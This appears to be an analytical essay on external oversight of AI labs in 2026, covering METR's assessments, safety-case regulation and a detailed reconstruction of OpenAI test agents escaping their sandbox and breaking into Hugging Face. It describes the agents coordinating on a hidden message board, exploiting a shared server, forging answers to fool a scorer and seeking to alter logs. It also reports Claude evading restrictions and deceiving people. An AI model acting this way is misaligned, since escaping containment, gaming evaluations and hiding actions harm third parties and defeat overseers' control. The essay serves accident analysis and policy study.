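The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Since the 1990s, British regulations have barred companies from operating an offshore installation until the regulator has accepted the installation's safety case. A regulator in this position can see the evidence and delay or stop operations, and the company has to persuade the regulator that they are safe.

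The evidence that this prevents accidents is encouraging but weak. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in 2011 that, between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places, and the United States had no such requirement. But the European figures include Norway, where the regulator doesn't formally accept safety cases, and Britain made many other changes after Piper Alpha. Offshore deaths also result largely from ordinary accidents, so the death rate is a poor guide to the risk of rare explosions.

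In 2011, Nancy Leveson looked for empirical comparisons of safety cases with other kinds of regulation and found no careful ones. The Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006 had a safety case. Requiring a safety case probably helps when the regulator can tell a good argument from a bad one, which would be hard for AI because the companies employ a large share of the experts.

### METR inside four companies

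No AI regulator works like this yet. METR does the most detailed outside checking, and it is a nonprofit with no legal powers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored it, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report, but none could veto that report as a whole.

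METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this reassurance to weaken within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

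METR acknowledges that, to get this access, it let any company withdraw without the public being told, at any time before the company approved the use of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies finished, but not whether any others started and withdrew. If a fifth company had joined and dropped out, and its monitoring was the worst of the five, the report could have been accurate about the other four but misleading about the industry.

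METR also objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It did these things partly to preserve its relationships with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

The exercise wasn't tied to any release, which made it easier to look at internal use but meant that METR had no release to delay.

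### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The second exercise was deeper but narrower, covering only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it between 12 August and 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

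METR's central estimate of the speed-up was 2 times, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that access to recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up on the main benchmark index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks that without those models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

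The public can check much less of this than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still state its broad conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

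Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR also describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same data might have reached a different view. Nobody outside the two organisations can check, because they don't have access to that evidence.

Anthropic still has a serious reason not to publish the evidence. If it shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could help rivals do the same and increase the danger METR was assessing. Giving a second, unconnected team confidential access would solve part of the problem, because the public could at least see whether the two teams agreed.

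### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR also reviews what Anthropic writes about its own risks. For a pilot review in October 2025, METR had access to unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025).

The sharpest disagreement so far concerns the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it. The supporting survey of 16 staff members was small and poorly framed, with answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters when each answer is about 6 percent of the total. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate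 it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since the release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The review appeared on 8 May, about three months after people began using the model.

Anthropic prepared corrections in response. METR reviewed the planned changes in a second document and expected the public report to reflect them. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had also reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on the same model, dated 11 February and 3 March. These reviews improved the written arguments, but none seems to have changed a decision about a model.

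Some reviews are also much less thorough than others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". A reviewer who reads only the report will miss any alarming test result that staff leave out of it, however carefully they read.

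Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all its conclusions. If the conclusions had been worse, Anthropic could have used its veto without readers knowing.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced better terms in October 2026. A METR team now has access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its results (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

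This lets METR see much more and makes it somewhat more able to disagree. It doesn't let METR delay or stop anything, and Anthropic has no obligation to renew the invitation.

METR takes no payment for these assessments, although companies supply access and free computing tokens. METR's *Updates* mentions about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026, so METR can easily afford to lose the tokens, but it would struggle without the access. METR also has a stake in the frameworks because it proposed the idea in 2023, with help from Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

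METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with Britain's AI Security Institute, and advises the European AI Office. A blind spot in its methods could therefore affect several companies and regulators at once, just as a common cause can make several safeguards fail together.

More evaluators would help, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, the biosecurity group that designed the virology test, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has a different tie to Anthropic. In December 2025, it announced a partnership that included training about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, so it makes money from Claude while evaluating the company behind it. The partnership doesn't make Accenture's findings wrong, but readers should know about it.

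In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself rather than for METR, doubts that anyone is ready to audit AI safety. She points out that an auditor needs a standard claim to check, and that companies don't make claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring the danger. She would rather see companies publish the evidence so that outside researchers can work out what the standards should be. Her objection is weaker for simple facts that an auditor could check today, such as whether a company ran the monitoring it promised.

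### Laws with few visible results

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appeared to have announced a penalty for breaking a framework, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had not been publicly resolved.

It is too early to conclude that the laws are ineffective. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had been able to issue fines for four months. California or the Commission could be investigating in private. Regulators may also have privately used their powers to ask questions, which would be useful but would give the public no way to judge whether a developer was following its framework.

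California's main power is to receive information. Companies must send the state summaries of their risk assessments and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The European Commission has more power under the AI Act, which lets it demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a model can already be in use when the Commission objects.

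OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals, but that the safeguards might be needed anyway. Lawmakers can spare small companies that cost by keeping the existing revenue threshold, which already exempts them.

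OpenAI's proposals would give companies more duties but, unlike the emergency shutdown power recommended to California in November, wouldn't let anyone else stop them. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. That is close to the British offshore system, but Anthropic presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry and doesn't submit its own releases to such a body.

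Congress could obtain some of the hidden evidence without a new licensing system. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants lawmakers to see METR's full findings. Lawmakers could read the redacted material in confidence, which would keep it from rivals but let someone other than Anthropic and the outsiders it invited judge it.

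## One accident traced through: OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do either. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. OpenAI and outside researchers have since published detailed accounts, and those accounts make the accident a good test of the explanations that older cases suggest: narrow scope, parts studied separately, time pressure, weak inference, tolerated warnings and weak review.

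The break-in fell short of a catastrophe. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, its agents (copies of a model working with tools) ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible.

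OpenAI published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also came out that day. Two METR researchers wrote it with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in, when OpenAI accidentally gave some agents impossible tasks. One task required files from the internet, which the agent couldn't access. Agents started leaving notes for each other on an internal server meant only to supply software packages, and the notes grew into a message board.

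The table follows OpenAI's technical report, except for the 11 June entry, which comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | tried and failed to reach the internet; left a note asking for a missing file | no response on record |
| 26 May | reached the internet indirectly | around this time, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
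| 11 June | | started training the model that later led the attack |
| 26 June | took administrator control of the package server | |
| 27 June | | investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | overloaded the server until it failed | found signs of a break-in and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | | brought a rebuilt server online and resumed hacking tests |
| 8 July | reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
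| 10–13 July | found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke into its systems | |
| 16–17 July | | after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, asked it whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | investigated a new alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | connected the two incidents, then told the public |

OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests nine days after its agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation, so it might soon have made the connection itself.

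### What OpenAI relied on

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each, a model has to exploit a specific software weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most its models could do. This is ordinary elicitation, but it meant the test environment had to provide the protection that filters provide for customers.

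Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. It could reach the package server, which had some internet access. Agents on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate, and a security tool monitored the research network for suspicious activity. In its first statement about the accident, OpenAI (2026) called this "a highly isolated environment".

OpenAI hasn't published a risk assessment of the test itself, but its technical report lists the risks that the network controls addressed: uncontrolled connections to the outside, forbidden destinations, and too little visibility of what a model did on the network. So OpenAI had considered that an agent might reach the internet. The list doesn't mention agents working together, and the report calls their coordination "unexpected".

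The report also doesn't name anyone who approved the reduced safeguards. It would be useful to know whether that person considered each model separately, because the two models involved were very different. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already in limited release. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the research model.

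### Monitors that covered other work

There is strong evidence that the accident happened partly because monitoring was too narrow in scope. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning during its riskiest internal work, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

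That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for. And an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. The security tool had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the test continued.

OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it might have kept without spoiling the measurement, such as the instructions its customers' agents get to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. A hacking test is pointless with a filter that blocks hacking, but probably still works if the model is told to leave other systems alone. In experiments after the accident, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT could reduce the rate of attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

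### The alert of 27 June

Tolerated warnings have the clearest support of all. OpenAI's staff had three chances to recognise the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June, the security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required." OpenAI doesn't say who gave this advice, why they gave it, or whether anyone senior reviewed it.

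The next chance came on 5 July, when staff found that somebody had taken administrator control of the failed server. They removed the agents' credentials, closed the known routes and rebuilt the server. But the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. They treated the case as a security breach, and OpenAI went on testing the model whose agents had broken in.

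As with the waivers before Challenger, the people in charge didn't know what others in the organisation knew. The case fits normalization of deviance less well, because nothing OpenAI has published shows that its staff analysed the danger and recorded why they accepted it, as NASA's staff did. People saw the warnings, but the record doesn't show that they gradually came to regard them as normal.

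Stopping the run on 27 June wouldn't necessarily have prevented the break-in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards, and their model had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI later found that during one of the model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and sometimes earned rewards for it. Staff would also have had to find out why the agents were behaving this way and keep the model out of further tests until they had dealt with the cause.

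### One server behind several barriers

The record also supports the idea that OpenAI looked at parts separately. Its barriers against internet access and communication between agents both depended on the package server. Agents in separate sandboxes shared the server and, for a time, a password to it. A single weak point could therefore defeat both barriers, which makes this a common-cause failure like the flood at Arkema's plant. In its report, OpenAI draws the same lesson and calls for safeguards that work independently of one another.

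Judging agents one at a time gives a misleading picture too. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure). An assessment of one agent would put the risk at 0.1 percent. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,200</sup> ≈ 0.70

or 70 percent. If they share a message board, one agent's success can then help all the others.

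METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

The division of work among OpenAI's staff also mattered. One team knew about the message board in May and responders knew about it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not. A security team can also fix a hole in a server without investigating why a model tried to get through it. OpenAI acknowledges that at the time it hadn't understood what the message board meant for containment or for the models' alignment.

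### A tested sandbox and an untrustworthy score

OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox before the accident, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. Testing a barrier shows only that it resists the attacks tried, and these agents were unusually good at finding new ones, which was the ability OpenAI was trying to measure. The repairs in July illustrate the same problem. On 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but about 35 hours later an agent got through. OpenAI doesn't say whether its staff relied on those early failures when they restarted the tests, so the record is only partial evidence of weak inference.

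The test's scores would also have been hard to interpret. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without hacking the assigned software. According to METR, they could have received credit for submitting those flags, because OpenAI's scoring apparently didn't check how an agent had obtained its answer. The agents believed that it did, so they spent days looking for ways to make their work appear legitimate, including ways to alter the records of their actions.

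METR and OpenAI describe the purpose of the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that most already had a way to generate answers and were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's shorter account partly supports METR's conclusion, noting that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right flag. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers might stop an agent that is trying to steal them, but it wouldn't stop one that already has them and is trying to find out how it will be graded.

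Impossible tasks were a major cause in either case. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way, but only 22 percent had never been solved. If both figures are right, models had already produced correct flags for some of those tasks in other ways, and a high score would have overstated their skill at the intended exercise.

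METR's findings have their own weakness. Its researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught several errors in the model's work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Deadlines and reviewers

The published record doesn't show whether a deadline influenced any decision. OpenAI resumed the tests quickly, two days after discovering the break-in on its server, but no report mentions a date staff had to meet. The main model had no launch date because OpenAI never planned to release it. OpenAI began a limited release of Sol on 26 June, the day before the first alert, but nothing published connects the two events.

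The record does contradict one version of the time-pressure explanation, that the testing was too short. OpenAI gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, to see the most they could do. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to find and use the message board. A shorter test might have prevented the accident, but OpenAI would have learned less about what its models could do.

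The record contains little about review before the accident. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but OpenAI doesn't say whether either had examined the plan for the test. Outside reviewers looked mainly at the agents. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about which models took part, how they behaved and why. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned reforms. METR could therefore explain in detail why an agent joined the attack, but no one outside OpenAI can explain in nearly as much detail why the test continued after 27 June.

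### Why California's reporting duty didn't apply

Senate Bill 53's 15-day reporting rule did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the accident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The rule covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and this one did neither. KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

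The first reason is easier to defend than the second. A law that required a report of every failed safeguard would produce more reports than the state could handle. Excusing what happens inside a hacking test also makes sense, since the model is supposed to attack things there. But OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking against assigned targets, and the excuse is much weaker once the model attacks a company that never agreed to take part.

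Even under a broader duty, the deadline would have depended on what counts as discovering an incident. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public. If they had started with the alert of 27 June, it would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Counting from the alert would be more useful, but it would require companies to report escapes from control before anyone knows whether they caused harm.

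A report to the state also wouldn't automatically reach the public or other companies at risk. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It removed the package server from the research environment where the agents had used it, and tightened restrictions on internet access. It also extended its monitoring, held back its largest training run, and began rewarding models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It now also plans to run alignment tests on models it uses only internally.

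The most important change for decisions like the one on 27 June is a new rule for alerts. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the on-call staff considered whether stopping was required.

The rule's value depends on which alerts count as severe, and OpenAI was still working that out in August. The alert of 27 June began as unusual network scanning, which might not qualify. OpenAI was also still developing a system that stops tests automatically when nobody responds, so staff still had to act. It planned to specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

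On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator control. That model was from the same family as Astra but had different final training. Cleaning up after such an accident therefore requires finding what the agents left behind, as well as locking away the model and stopping its agents.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

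The largest gaps are about people's decisions. OpenAI has not published the reason for continuing on 27 June, the approval for testing with reduced safeguards, or an account of what the team that saw the activity in May did next. In August, it was still reviewing how it had handled early signs of trouble, and it conceded that it should have responded faster to some of them.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR's report describes some of the instructions, which told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that other methods would fail. OpenAI redacted some information about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property.

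The number of such escapes is also unclear. In the week of its first statement, OpenAI disclosed that a model had got out of its sandbox during other testing. Fortune (2026) describes it as the same unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face, while KQED describes it as a different one. OpenAI said on 28 July that its models had also used exposed credentials to get into a few accounts during other evaluations, but that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

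### Claude and the government websites

Anthropic's disclosures show that this behaviour isn't limited to one company's models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

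Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than incidents from its own hacking tests that it reported in July and September. In its September assessment, it described those incidents as misaligned behaviour but wrote that each involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide its actions. When Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so confusion about whether the target was real can't fully explain what it did.

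Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that models had also made use of misconfigured sandboxes in its own tests, although none of these cases compromised an outside system. The company built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In October it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

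Government testers have seen similar behaviour. Liu and Gold reported for CNN that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with lowered safeguards, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code.

It is harder to tell whether the two companies mishandled warnings in similar ways. Anthropic gives less detail about each case in its October report, partly because the affected organisations asked not to be named, so outsiders can't follow its staff's decisions day by day as they can for parts of OpenAI's case. Even less is known about other developers. In July, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean they had had none.
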